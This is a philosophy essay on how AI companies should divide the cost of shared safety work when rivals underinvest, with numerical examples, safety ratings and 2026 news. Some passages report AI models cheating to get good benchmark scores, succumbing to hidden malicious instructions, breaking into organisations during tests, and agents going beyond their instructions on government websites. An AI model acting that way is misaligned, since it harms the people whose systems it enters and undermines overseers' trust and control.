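Collins's argument may prove less than she thinks. Fair shares, as Horton and Finley define them, require several people with duties of their own and a fair way to divide the work, but not a group that can act. Murphy's cap survives for the same reason, since his principle applies to each person individually, although he explains it by describing beneficence as a joint project. Miller's account is more vulnerable because he assigns the duty of rescue to a group of bystanders before dividing it. Owen's neighbourhood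 with its lifeguard rota would pass Collins's test because it makes collective decisions.

Other philosophers deny that a group needs a decision-making procedure to have duties. Igneski (2020) argues that a group has a duty as a group when there is evidence that it can prevent a harm and its members know this or should know it. The leading AI companies seem to meet both conditions for many shared safety goods. They can afford better tests, and several publish documents describing the dangers that the tests are meant to detect.

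Collins (2022), in *Abilities and Obligations*, also leaves some room for small groups to bear obligations. She says that groups which are not agents cannot bear them, "at least not if those groups are large-scale", and gives humanity and carbon emitters as examples. Her reason is that an obligation has to be able to guide action. Nobody can instruct humanity and get a reply, but the leaders of half a dozen companies can meet and say what each company will do.

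Small groups can also acquire a common purpose informally. In a reply to critics, Collins discusses people riding together on a trail when one of them falls. Once the others exchange worried looks or stop riding, they have become what she calls a coalition, though they still have no procedure for making group decisions. She denies that they now hold a single duty jointly. According to Björnsson, in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, she thinks that saying such a group has a duty should mean that each member has a duty to coordinate with the others.

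This duty to coordinate is the part of her view most relevant to AI labs. Under a principle in her book *Group Duties*, when no other group is better able to meet a moral demand, a group's members have "a duty to be responsive to the others", so that together they produce the result or form a body that can. Collins adds in *Beyond Individualism* that people have duties to signal their willingness to coordinate when they could do more good together than separately. A lab can signal its willingness with little effort by proposing a common test or publishing figures that its rivals keep private. For example, thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time, a measure of how well they predict text, and suggested that others could use it to follow the pace of progress.

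Some labs' signals that they would pause are too hedged to be much use. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, notes in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and that the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. Each would stop only if companies in several countries stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None has said what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide, so a rival that wanted to accept the offer would not know how.

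### Promises that companies have exchanged

Collins argues that group members' commitments to each other can require one of them to pay for harm that another has caused. She starts from a case of Miller's in which Bert steals Anne's money and runs away. Charles, who happens to be nearby, does not owe Anne compensation. In Collins's variation, Bert and Charles have committed to each other to put on free concerts in the town square. As Bert wheels his piano away, he drops it despite taking reasonable care and breaks Anne's foot, and he has no money for her hospital bill. Collins thinks Charles must help pay it.

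Her general rule applies when people have exchanged commitments to pursue a permissible end, harm results from someone's reasonable pursuit of it, and nobody's wrongdoing determines who should remedy it. Each of them then owes something towards the remedy, partly as a duty to the others. She compares the arrangement to insurance that people opt into. People count as having committed themselves, even without explicit promises, if a reasonable observer would say they had and they would admit it on honest reflection.

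The word "reasonable" keeps the rule from applying widely among AI companies. Collins imagines two people who have committed to each other to cut their emissions. If one of them recklessly runs over a child while cycling to work, the other owes nothing for it. A rival that wrongfully neglects safety is more like the reckless cyclist than like Bert with his piano, so the rule would not make a careful lab answer for the neglect. The rule might apply if several labs agreed on a testing standard, one of them followed it carefully, and its model hurt people anyway because the standard had missed the danger. The others would have relied on the same standard and could easily have been in that lab's place.

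So it matters what the companies have committed to. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies set the thresholds themselves, and the promises are mostly about their own models. They agreed to work towards sharing information, but not to pay for a share of any joint work.

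The Frontier Model Forum comes closer to a common task. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 as an industry nonprofit, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its members work on common safety practices, and in 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. They also worked with philanthropists to set up a fund for independent safety research that began with just over $10 million. The forum is a group agent by Collins's test because it has staff and a way of making decisions. If it gave each member a job and one failed to do it, the others could take up the slack in her strict sense. But the forum cannot create a share for a company that has not joined.

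In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and a co-founder of OpenAI, signed the White House accord with President Trump. The accord gives each company separate duties, although its title, which Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", suggests a shared one. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), begins from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each signatory promises to monitor its models, give an internal team the power to check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all this.

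CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the deadlines that the companies and officials agreed on in December. The companies are to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place a month later. They "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by that later date.

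These are exchanged commitments in Collins's sense. A company that hires its auditor on time now has more standing to reproach one that does not, but it cannot take up the slack by hiring a second auditor for itself. The only task the signatories took on together was to meet regularly and agree on standards. They still have a good deal to write, since the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If six companies agree to draft a standard and two of them send nobody, the other four can do the missing work and fairly complain about it.

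Congress could do more than the companies have to settle these questions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones. A regulator could go further and charge every developer a levy for shared testing. The law would then set each developer's share, and a developer that did not pay would plainly be in default.

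### Why a lab is not a bystander

Unlike the adults at Singer's pond, who did not put the children in the water, an AI company adds to the danger it might help to prevent. Its own models can cause accidents, and when it releases a stronger model, rivals have a reason to release theirs sooner and test them less. Amodei has admitted that his company speeds up the field by being ahead.

Suppose ten firms race to carry passengers across a lake, and the wash from their boats knocks swimmers over. One firm has a careful skipper who has never hit anybody. It still makes some of the waves and sells tickets for the race, so it is not a mere bystander when swimmers get into trouble. Part of what it owes them comes from the duty not to harm, which Murphy's limit on beneficence does not cover. The size of that part is hard to determine because the other firms choose their own speed.

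Profit by itself is a weaker ground for responsibility. Collins supposes that Qantas had far more money than Air New Zealand and gained many of its passengers after the Erebus crash. She thinks Qantas would still owe the victims' families nothing, since neither wealth nor gain makes an outsider responsible for the harm. Similarly, if a rival's model caused a disaster and its customers moved to Anthropic, the extra income would not make Anthropic liable. But Qantas had done nothing to make its competitor's procedures worse, whereas a company that earns its money in a race that makes everyone less careful has helped make its competitors' procedures worse.

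Anthropic explains why it joined the race in the constitution it publishes for its Claude models. It calls its position a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI went further in one respect by promising to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead.

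A man who gets one of the last seats in a lifeboat by saying he is a doctor owes the injured more than the other passengers do. Anthropic's stated reason for its founding similarly adds to what it owes, because the company used that reason to recruit people and win some goodwill. Anthropic also expected other developers to neglect safety and said it was founded to deal with that, so their neglect is a poor excuse for doing less, and a fairly poor one for doing only an ordinary competitor's share.

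Critics doubt that the bet is working. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index want Anthropic to reverse the change to its promise to pause, and they criticise it for "questionable military engagements". The index also records that the company gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, so the evidence on its conduct is mixed.

The bet is harder to assess than the conduct. It succeeds only if Anthropic's safety work removes more risk than the company adds through its own models and by speeding up its rivals. Nobody has measured how much risk the safety work removes or how much speeding up rivals adds. A company could use this argument to justify almost any release, since each one helps it stay at the frontier, so it should say in advance what would convince it that the bet had failed.

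### Dividing ten billion dollars

Suppose five labs, A to E, have a total revenue of $200 billion, and the shared safety work they ought to support costs $10 billion a year. They might divide the cost by ability to pay, measured by revenue, or by contribution to the risk. A lab's share would then be $10 billion multiplied by its fraction of the total revenue or the total risk.

| Lab | Revenue ($bn) | Share by revenue ($bn) | Contribution to the risk | Share by risk ($bn) | Average of the two ($bn) |
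|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2.5 | 10% | 1 | 1.75 |
| B | 60 | 3 | 30% | 3 | 3 |
| C | 50 | 2.5 | 30% | 3 | 2.75 |
| D | 20 | 1 | 20% | 2 | 1.5 |
| E | 20 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 1 |

Under division by revenue, every lab pays 5 per cent, and the figures are easy to check. But this method doesn't account for how careful each lab is. Labs A and C pay the same, although C creates three times as much risk. The Qantas problem also arises again, because if ability to pay were all that mattered, there would be no reason to stop at AI companies when a rich oil company could pay too.

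Setting shares by risk fits the idea that the labs are repairing something they helped cause, and it rewards careful labs. But a small company's share can be more than it can sensibly pay. Lab D would pay a tenth of its revenue, and if it found the money by cutting back on containing its own models, everybody would be worse off. The percentages in the table are also invented. Labs would dispute real ones, and each would tend to give a low estimate of its own.

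Oddly, the rule can also raise one lab's share when another lab becomes safer. Suppose C improves its safeguards, cutting its risk from 30 units to 10 and the total from 100 to 80. If the shared work still costs $10 billion, C's share drops from $3 billion to $1.25 billion, while A's rises from $1 billion to $1.25 billion even though A has changed nothing. In practice, a lower total risk should mean less shared work to pay for, which would offset some of the increase.

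The last option is to divide the duty by how much each company benefits. Revenue is a rough measure of benefit too, and using it gives the same shares as ability to pay. Profit would be a better measure for some companies but misleading for others, since a lab can lose money every year while its owners grow rich on its rising value. A benefit rule would also include companies that train no leading models. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to many of the developers and gains whoever wins, so it might owe more than any lab.

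Contribution seems the best way to decide who belongs on the list, because it includes the companies that create the risk and excludes those that only have money. Ability to pay can then reduce the share of a company such as D. The last column does this by averaging the two measures, though the equal weights are arbitrary. Collins leaves open how people who owe a remedy should divide the burden.

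Who counts as a defaulter can depend on how shares are set. Suppose lab A spends $2 billion on shared work and lab D spends $1 billion. If shares are based on revenue, D has done its part and A is $500 million short. If they are based on risk, A has given twice what it owed and D only half. Each lab could in good faith accuse the other of defaulting, and neither would be obviously wrong.

### Who seems to be underinvesting

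Real companies do not publish figures like these, so outsiders rely on ratings. The broadest is the Future of Life Institute's index, whose Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies against fixed standards in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then across areas, using the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points.

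| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

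The last column is the most useful here. It covers companies' plans for controlling very powerful systems, including their published safety research and their support for outside researchers, which are the indicators closest to shared safety goods. No company scores above D+. If the reviewers are right, even the most careful lab may not yet have done its fair share, and such a lab should make up its own shortfall before it asks whether it must cover anyone else's.

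The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

The index is weaker evidence about companies' shares than about their practices. It holds companies of every size to one standard and does not measure spending, so it cannot show whether a small company has contributed as much as it could. It relies mostly on what companies choose to disclose, and the institute admits that it often cannot tell a secretive company from a careless one. The experts decide how much weight each indicator gets. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to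 prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reject that call and still spend heavily on safety. The evidence also predates OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which might have changed some grades.

Agreement with other ratings adds less than it might seem to, because some of the evidence is shared. SaferAI, a nonprofit that ranks companies' published safety frameworks, gave the institute its indicators and evidence on those frameworks, though the institute's reviewers did their own scoring. The index also uses the record of safety research kept by AI Lab Watch, a separate project.

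Tests of the models themselves are more independent, but they measure something else. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker with 17 benchmarks that the safety startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One benchmark measures how often models cheat to get a good score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. In another, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the models had to read. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attacks succeeding in 2.3 per cent of cases, while attacks on an open model from Nvidia succeeded in 94.3 per cent.

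So Google has one of the worst results on the first test and the best on the second, though with different models. A well-behaved model shows that a company took care with it, but is weak evidence of whether the company paid for research that others could use. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself. But it developed a dozen new benchmarks with Nvidia, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so these ratings also need some independent checking.

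### Default and honest disagreement

A low grade does not prove that a company has defaulted, because a company defaults only if it is wrong to contribute so little. The Future of Life Institute says that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of the most advanced AI and sometimes dismiss them, but the leaders may sincerely hold that view. If lab D in the example honestly believed that only $4 billion of the shared work was worth doing, it would put its share by revenue at $0.4 billion instead of $1 billion, and it could pay that amount believing it had done its part.

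Sincerity is not enough, however. Collins does not count people's conduct as reasonable if they have neglected to find out what they should, and the same standard suits companies. Before dismissing a danger, a lab should look for it. It should also tell regulators and investors the same thing it tells the public, and be able to say what evidence would change its mind.

By that standard, xAI would have trouble defending itself by claiming to disagree about the danger. Its head, Elon Musk, has warned about dangerous AI for more than a decade, yet the reviewers found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team. A company that believes in the danger and does little about it is much more clearly defaulting than one that doubts the danger.

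Earlier promises also limit the excuse. Mistral and Zhipu promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and in July 2026 the institute was still urging both to publish a full one. A company may change its mind about a risk, but it should say so openly, as Anthropic did when it changed its policy. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud were not among the sixteen signatories, so they broke no promise. They may also think that setting safety rules is the Chinese government's job. The reviewers say that, as a strategy for very advanced systems, this is "complete passivity". It may well be a mistake, but it is a view about who should do the work, which is different from refusing to do any.

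Whether a lab defaults or makes an honest mistake can change what a careful lab owes, at least on the fair-share view. If an honest mistake excuses D the way a broken leg excuses an adult, D drops out of the group that should contribute. The other four then divide the whole $10 billion, and A's share by revenue rises from $2.5 billion to about $2.8 billion. If D is cynical, A's share stays at $2.5 billion. It would be strange for A to owe more because its rival is sincere. A defender of fair shares can avoid this by saying that an honest mistake excuses D from blame but not from its duty, which seems right, since D has the money and could learn the truth. On Singer's view, D's motives don't affect what A owes, because the same work is left undone either way.

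If A wants D to change, it does have a reason to ask. It can publish its evidence of the danger and invite D's researchers to repeat the tests. If they do and still disagree, A may have something to learn from them. If D won't look at the evidence, it can no longer claim to have weighed it and come to a different conclusion.

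## How much a careful lab must give up

Most philosophers who think people must do more than their fair share when others default also think this duty has a limit, and a careful lab whose rivals default year after year needs to know what it is. The main proposals for that limit come from work on individuals and world poverty, and not all of them apply to companies.

### Singer's two stopping points

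Singer named two points at which a donor to famine relief might stop. The first is where giving more would begin to cause serious suffering to her or her dependants. The second, which he favours, is marginal utility, where giving more would cause them as much suffering as it prevented. A donor between the two points is already suffering, but her money still does more for a refugee than it would for her.

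A company cannot suffer, so for a lab both points must concern the people its spending affects. A well-paid engineer who loses part of her bonus is far from either point, so for most labs hardship hardly limits what Singer's view demands. The limit that matters comes from his remark that people who wear themselves out through overwork become less effective. A donor who gives away her bus fare can't get to work and has nothing to give next month. Labs make the same kind of argument when they say they must stay competitive to do good.

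### A permission to favour one's own projects

People care about their own friends, work and plans far more than an impartial observer would. A theory that always requires the best outcome ignores this, since it lets a person spend an evening with friends only when nothing else she could do would be better for the world. Scheffler (1994), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, proposes that each person may give her own interests a certain amount of extra weight. He calls this permission an agent-centred prerogative. Let S be the sacrifice that an act requires of her, B the amount by which it would improve the overall outcome, and M the weight she may give her own interests. She may then decline to act when:

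B ≤ M × S

Scheffler does not fix a value for the multiplier M. If M is 10 and an act requires an agent to sacrifice 3 units, the threshold is 30, so she may refuse when the act would improve the outcome by 20 units but not when it would improve it by 50. Unlike Murphy's cap, this permission does not depend on whether other people are doing their part.

Scheffler rejects the idea that morality could govern, say, half of a person's time and leave her free to do anything in the other half. By the same reasoning, a lab that gave a fifth of its computing power to safety research could not do as it liked with the rest. He also suggests that someone who makes a promise ordinarily gives up the right to give her own interests extra weight, so she may break the promise for the general good but not merely for her own. That is a serious restriction on labs, which have made many promises about safety.

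Scheffler's permission to do less than the most good fits a company awkwardly, because he bases it on the point of view each person has on her own life. An engineer may go home at six to see her children, even if an extra hour at work would do more good. It does not follow that her employer may spend $3 billion on a product launch when safety research would do more good. The company has no life to protect, so it can claim the permission only on behalf of particular people.

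### One sacrifice or the running total

Scheffler's permission gives little protection against a demand that keeps coming back. If each rescue does twenty times as much good as it takes from the rescuer, so do a thousand rescues together, and she must make them all even if she may give her own losses ten times their normal weight (M = 10). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, this repetition is one difference between Singer's pond and famine relief. A donor to famine relief is like someone who comes to a new pond as soon as she has left the last.

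Garrett Cullity asked how such a person should count her sacrifices. On an iterative approach, she treats each person in need as if he were the first and asks only whether this further sacrifice would be too great. On an aggregative approach, she also considers what she has already given up. Brand-Ballard, reviewing Cullity's *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, describes the strong case Cullity makes for the iterative approach. The reason to help a starving man is that he needs help, and he needs it no less because she has helped others. But giving up one cinema ticket or meal out is never a large enough sacrifice to justify leaving someone to die, so a person who counts this way gives up nearly all of them. Cullity calls this result the Extreme Demand.

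He does not think fair shares can block it. He argues that when most rich people default, the others should form a new group and divide the remaining work fairly, which raises their shares again.

Cullity has another reason for rejecting the Extreme Demand. Koltonski's *But I've Got My Own Life to Live* illustrates it with someone who needs a subway fare to reach an audition at a music school. If beneficence requires a bystander to pay the fare, a career in music cannot be wrong. But the Extreme Demand implies that it is wrong, because the musician could spend her life relieving famine. Cullity concludes that anyone who thinks we must help people pursue ordinary goals has to give up the Extreme Demand.

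Brand-Ballard is not persuaded by Cullity's argument, because a goal that is wrong on balance can still give other people some reason to help. Suppose a woman drops a bag of diamonds in a river, most of which she stole. The few she owns are still a reason to fetch the bag, even if the theft is a stronger reason to leave it. Koltonski also thinks Cullity's argument fails. He allows that the duty may be as heavy as Singer says, but argues that, if so, a world with so much desperate need wrongs the person whose life the duty takes over.

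If Cullity is right, people may count what they have already sacrificed when deciding whether they must do more. He imagines someone who meets people in mortal danger everywhere she goes, and thinks she may spend her mornings saving them and her afternoons on a life of her own. His view is still demanding, since *Requirement* (2004), a chapter of his book, defends some personal spending but not all of it.

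A lab faces the same choice between counting its sacrifices one at a time and adding them up. Suppose its rivals leave fifty shared safety projects undone, each costing $100 million, for a total of $5 billion. If the lab has $50 billion in annual revenue, each project takes 0.2 per cent of it. No single project is a large enough sacrifice to excuse the lab, so on the iterative approach it owes all fifty, and another fifty next year if its rivals default again.

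One way to use a running total is to limit how much the lab must ever give beyond its fair share. If the limit is $15 billion and the lab gives an extra $3 billion a year, it reaches the limit after five years. After that, it would have no duty to give anything extra, even to pay one engineer to check a benchmark for impossible tasks. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar objection to lifetime limits on giving, which would excuse a generous donor from spending a dollar to save a drowning child.

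The other way is to let M rise as the total grows. Suppose M starts at 10 and rises by 2 for each year the lab has already covered for its rivals. A project that prevents $15 of harm per dollar spent is compulsory for three years and optional from the fourth, when M reaches 16. A project that prevents $40 of harm per dollar stays compulsory for fifteen years. This seems better than a fixed limit because the lab gives up the least valuable work first. It also gives the lab credit for past efforts, unlike Murphy's cap. A lab that neglected safety for years should likewise start with a lower M than one that had always done its part.

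But a running total of past sacrifices matters less for a company than for a person. A woman cannot get back the years she spends rescuing strangers, while a company earns new revenue every year. Giving 8 per cent of that revenue is no harder in the tenth year than in the first, unless the earlier giving has let rivals pull ahead. If giving slows the company's growth so that it shrinks by 3 per cent a year relative to its rivals, after ten years it will be about 26 per cent smaller than if it had kept pace with them. A lab should count this accumulated loss of position rather than simply add up what it has spent.

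### Five labs and a missing five billion

The five labs in the earlier example ought to support $10 billion of shared safety work a year. At 5 per cent of revenue, A and C owe $2.5 billion each, B owes $3 billion, and D and E owe $1 billion each. Suppose that A gives $2.5 billion, B $1 billion, C $0.5 billion, D nothing and E $1 billion. A and E have given their full shares, but the total is $5 billion short. Suppose also that either A or E could do any of the missing work.

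| View | A owes ($bn) | E owes ($bn) | Left undone ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy | 2.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Miller, as a matter of justice | 2.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Owen, with no ceiling | 6.07 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Singer, if E stops at its share | 7.5 | 1 (gives) | 0 |
| Owen, with a ceiling of 8 per cent of revenue | 4 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

On Murphy's view, A and E have already done all they must. A may even owe slightly less than $2.5 billion, because Murphy's cap also counts what A would gain if the others complied. If the research the others failed to do would have saved A half a billion dollars, full compliance would have cost A a net $2 billion, and that is the most it must give up now.

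Miller's view gives the same figures for justice, though A and E may have a humanitarian duty to do more.

Owen would have A and E divide everything the defaulters leave. B and C give $1.5 billion between them, so $8.5 billion remains. A has five-sevenths of the two compliers' combined revenue, so it owes about $6.07 billion and E owes about $2.43 billion, roughly 12 per cent of revenue each. Cullity's argument for a new group leads to the same division, before he considers any limit on sacrifice.

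On Singer's view, what A owes depends on how much E gives. If E stops at $1 billion, A must cover the remaining $7.5 billion, which is 15 per cent of A's revenue. If E gives more, A owes correspondingly less. A may stop sooner only if the next billion would do more good elsewhere.

The last row applies Owen's view with an upper limit of 8 per cent. Owen says that the burden must not be unreasonable, but his argument does not set that figure. A limit below 5 per cent would excuse A and E from part of their fair shares. A limit above about 12.1 per cent would have no effect, because they could close the whole gap without reaching it. Anyone who accepts Owen's view and thinks fair shares are affordable therefore has to choose a limit between those figures. At 8 per cent, A gives $4 billion, E gives $1.6 billion, and $2.9 billion of work stays undone. If A and E plan together, they can at least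 make sure that the undone work is the least useful.

Horton thinks unfairness matters more as the extra burden grows, and would probably let A stop somewhere between its fair share and Owen's figure. How far A must go depends on how much good the work would do.

### Who wrongs whom

Every view holds that B, C and D have wronged the people whom the missing work would have protected. The views differ on what A does wrong, if anything, by stopping at $2.5 billion. On Murphy's view, it wrongs nobody. On Owen's reading of Miller, people at risk have at most a secondary complaint against it. On Owen's own view, A fails in a duty of justice to them. If E has meanwhile given its $2.43 billion, E can also complain that A has not joined in dividing the burden fairly.

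Under the 8 per cent ceiling, A and E have done all they must once they have given $5.6 billion between them. If someone is harmed because nobody did the remaining $2.9 billion of work, only B, C and D have wronged that person.

A and E have given $1.5 billion and $0.6 billion more than their shares, and Finley would let them seek compensation. If they divided the $2.1 billion in proportion to each defaulter's shortfall, B and C would owe them $0.84 billion each and D would owe them $0.42 billion. The defaulters would still owe the public the $2.9 billion of work that nobody has done, which brings their total debt to the $5 billion they failed to give.

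### Who pays when a company gives something up

When A spends money on work its rivals neglect, the burden falls on its owners if profits drop, on its staff if it hires fewer people or holds down salaries, and on its customers if it raises prices or delays a product. A ceiling set as a share of revenue does not distinguish between these cases. Taking $1.5 billion from the gains of wealthy founders demands a much smaller sacrifice than taking it from hospitals that use A's models to read scans.

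The owners have the weakest complaint. Most can spread their risks, and an investor who holds shares in several labs may gain at B some of what he loses at A. Staff can leave, though many will have turned down better pay elsewhere to work on safety. Customers can usually leave too, but if they go to a more careless lab, they add to the problem. So A should take the money from profits first, as far as it can without losing the investment it needs.

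A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit it must pursue. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against that benefit and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, so it is a poor excuse for them to say that the law obliges them to put shareholders first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's for-profit business became one in October 2025. Their directors could decide to spend 8 per cent of revenue on shared safety research, provided they were well informed, had no personal stake in the decision, and did not choose something no sensible businessperson would approve.

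The law permits this but does not require it. People who might suffer in an AI accident cannot sue the directors for balancing competing interests badly, and only stockholders with a large enough stake can. OpenAI accepted a stricter rule in its 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general, which requires its directors to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions about OpenAI's own business and technology. That rule supports stopping a dangerous training run more clearly than it supports paying for research that a rival neglected.

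### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up in 2026

Both companies stopped some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it would pause reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The pause followed the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety.

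Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing used to run the models it monitored. At that rate, a lab that spent $5 billion a year running such models would spend another $1 billion monitoring them.

On 31 August, Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted cyber evaluations by outside organisations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, according to Anadolu Agency, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

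In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. It was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI said it would not resume until it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*. Reuters then reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

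These were real sacrifices, but neither company was doing work that others had failed to do. OpenAI was trying to keep its own agents out of other people's computers, which it had a duty to do whatever its rivals did. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the company explains that it slowed down to meet its own standards. A driver who buys new brakes can't deduct the bill from what she gives to charity, and a lab should not count this kind of spending towards its share of the $10 billion or towards an 8 per cent ceiling on shared work.

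The pauses are some evidence about whether a lab can afford restraint. OpenAI slowed down in August even though Meta did not. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Sam Altman called for common safety standards across the industry and said that OpenAI would continue its own measures in the meantime. By December, Gray Swan's tracker included a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the shelved release had not ended the series. A leading company can evidently survive pauses of two weeks, which is less than 4 per cent of a year, but they don't show what would happen to one that gave up 8 per cent of its revenue every year.

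### Staying competitive in order to do good

A careful lab can argue that giving more now would make it less useful later. It needs revenue to pay for safety research, advanced models to study, and a leading position so that rivals and governments will listen to it. If it fell behind because it spent too much on work its rivals neglected, the public might lose more than it gained.

The argument from competition differs from Scheffler's permission to favour oneself because it is about results. Scheffler distinguishes that permission from the claim that looking after oneself produces the best results. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick made a claim about results when he argued that most people work hardest when self-interest motivates them. A lab that uses the argument from competition therefore has to show that holding money back would do more good.

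The Stanford Encyclopedia retells a case from Bernard Williams that helps to show when such an argument works. George, a chemist, has strong moral objections to chemical and biological weapons. People urge him to take a job developing them because he could slow the work down, while the chemist who would otherwise take it would work with more enthusiasm. Williams thought it absurd to require this of him. But suppose George accepts in order to slow the work. His reason holds only while he works more slowly than the other chemist would have, so he loses it if he has to match that chemist's output to keep the job. Likewise, a lab loses its reason for staying among the leaders if it has to copy its careless rivals' practices to do so.

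The argument for holding back also depends on how soon the lab's help will be needed. Suppose A has $50 billion in revenue and can either give 8 per cent of it each year and grow by 10 per cent a year, or give 5 per cent and grow by 15 per cent. These figures favour the argument, since 3 per cent of revenue is unlikely to buy 5 points of extra growth. A's first gift would be $4 billion at the higher rate and $2.5 billion at the lower. Giving 5 per cent does not produce the larger annual gift until the twelfth year, and the total given does not catch up until the seventeenth. If A expects the greatest dangers within ten years, it should give the 8 per cent. Holding back makes sense only if the dangers are far off, or if the extra spending would damage A's position much more than in this example.

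Doing more than its fair share can seriously damage a lab. It might have to choose between a safety project and the computing power for its next model, and without that model it might lose most of its customers and the staff who study such systems. If its research also depended on access to the most advanced models, the project could reduce safety overall. In that case, the lab would have a sound argument against taking on the project.

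But a lab can make this argument every year, whatever the facts. It can say it needs the money to catch up when it is behind, to keep its position when it is level, and to stay in front when it is ahead. Its rivals can make the argument too. If all five labs used it to justify giving nothing, none of the $10 billion of work would be done, although each would say it was preserving its ability to help. At best, the argument works for labs that would use their position differently from the rivals who would replace them.

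A lab that is sincere about the argument can predict how many customers it will lose if it gives $4 billion instead of $2.5 billion, and then check. If it predicts a loss of 10 per cent and loses 1 per cent, it should give more the following year. It can also commit to giving more once it reaches a set point, such as a six-month lead or a certain level of profit, and let outside evaluators confirm when it gets there. If it then finds a new reason to wait, it is using the argument as an excuse.

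The lab's other spending is also evidence. If competition keeps it from spending another $1.5 billion on safety research, it should also have little money for expensive advertising or for projects with no clear connection to its competitive position. The record over several years matters more than any single budget. If competition is what limits the lab's giving, that giving should rise as its position improves. If its revenue doubles twice and its spending on shared safety work barely changes, the added money has evidently gone to something else.

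### Leaving the competition

A lab that can't meet its duties while competing could stop competing by closing, selling its business, or becoming a research organisation that no longer builds leading models. OpenAI allowed for something like this in its 2018 charter, where it promised to stand aside for a safety-minded rival.

Most views of beneficence let a person refuse to sacrifice her life. A company's closure is not morally equivalent to a death. Its staff lose their jobs and its owners lose money, which can be serious, but skilled engineers will usually find other work. So a lab cannot refuse a sacrifice just because it would have to close. It has to justify staying open by what that does for people.

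Suppose A closes and its $50 billion in revenue moves to the other four labs in proportion to their size. B's revenue becomes $80 billion, C's about $66.7 billion, and D's and E's about $26.7 billion each. If every lab keeps giving the same percentage, shared safety spending falls from $5 billion to about $3.3 billion, because most of A's customers have moved to companies that give less.

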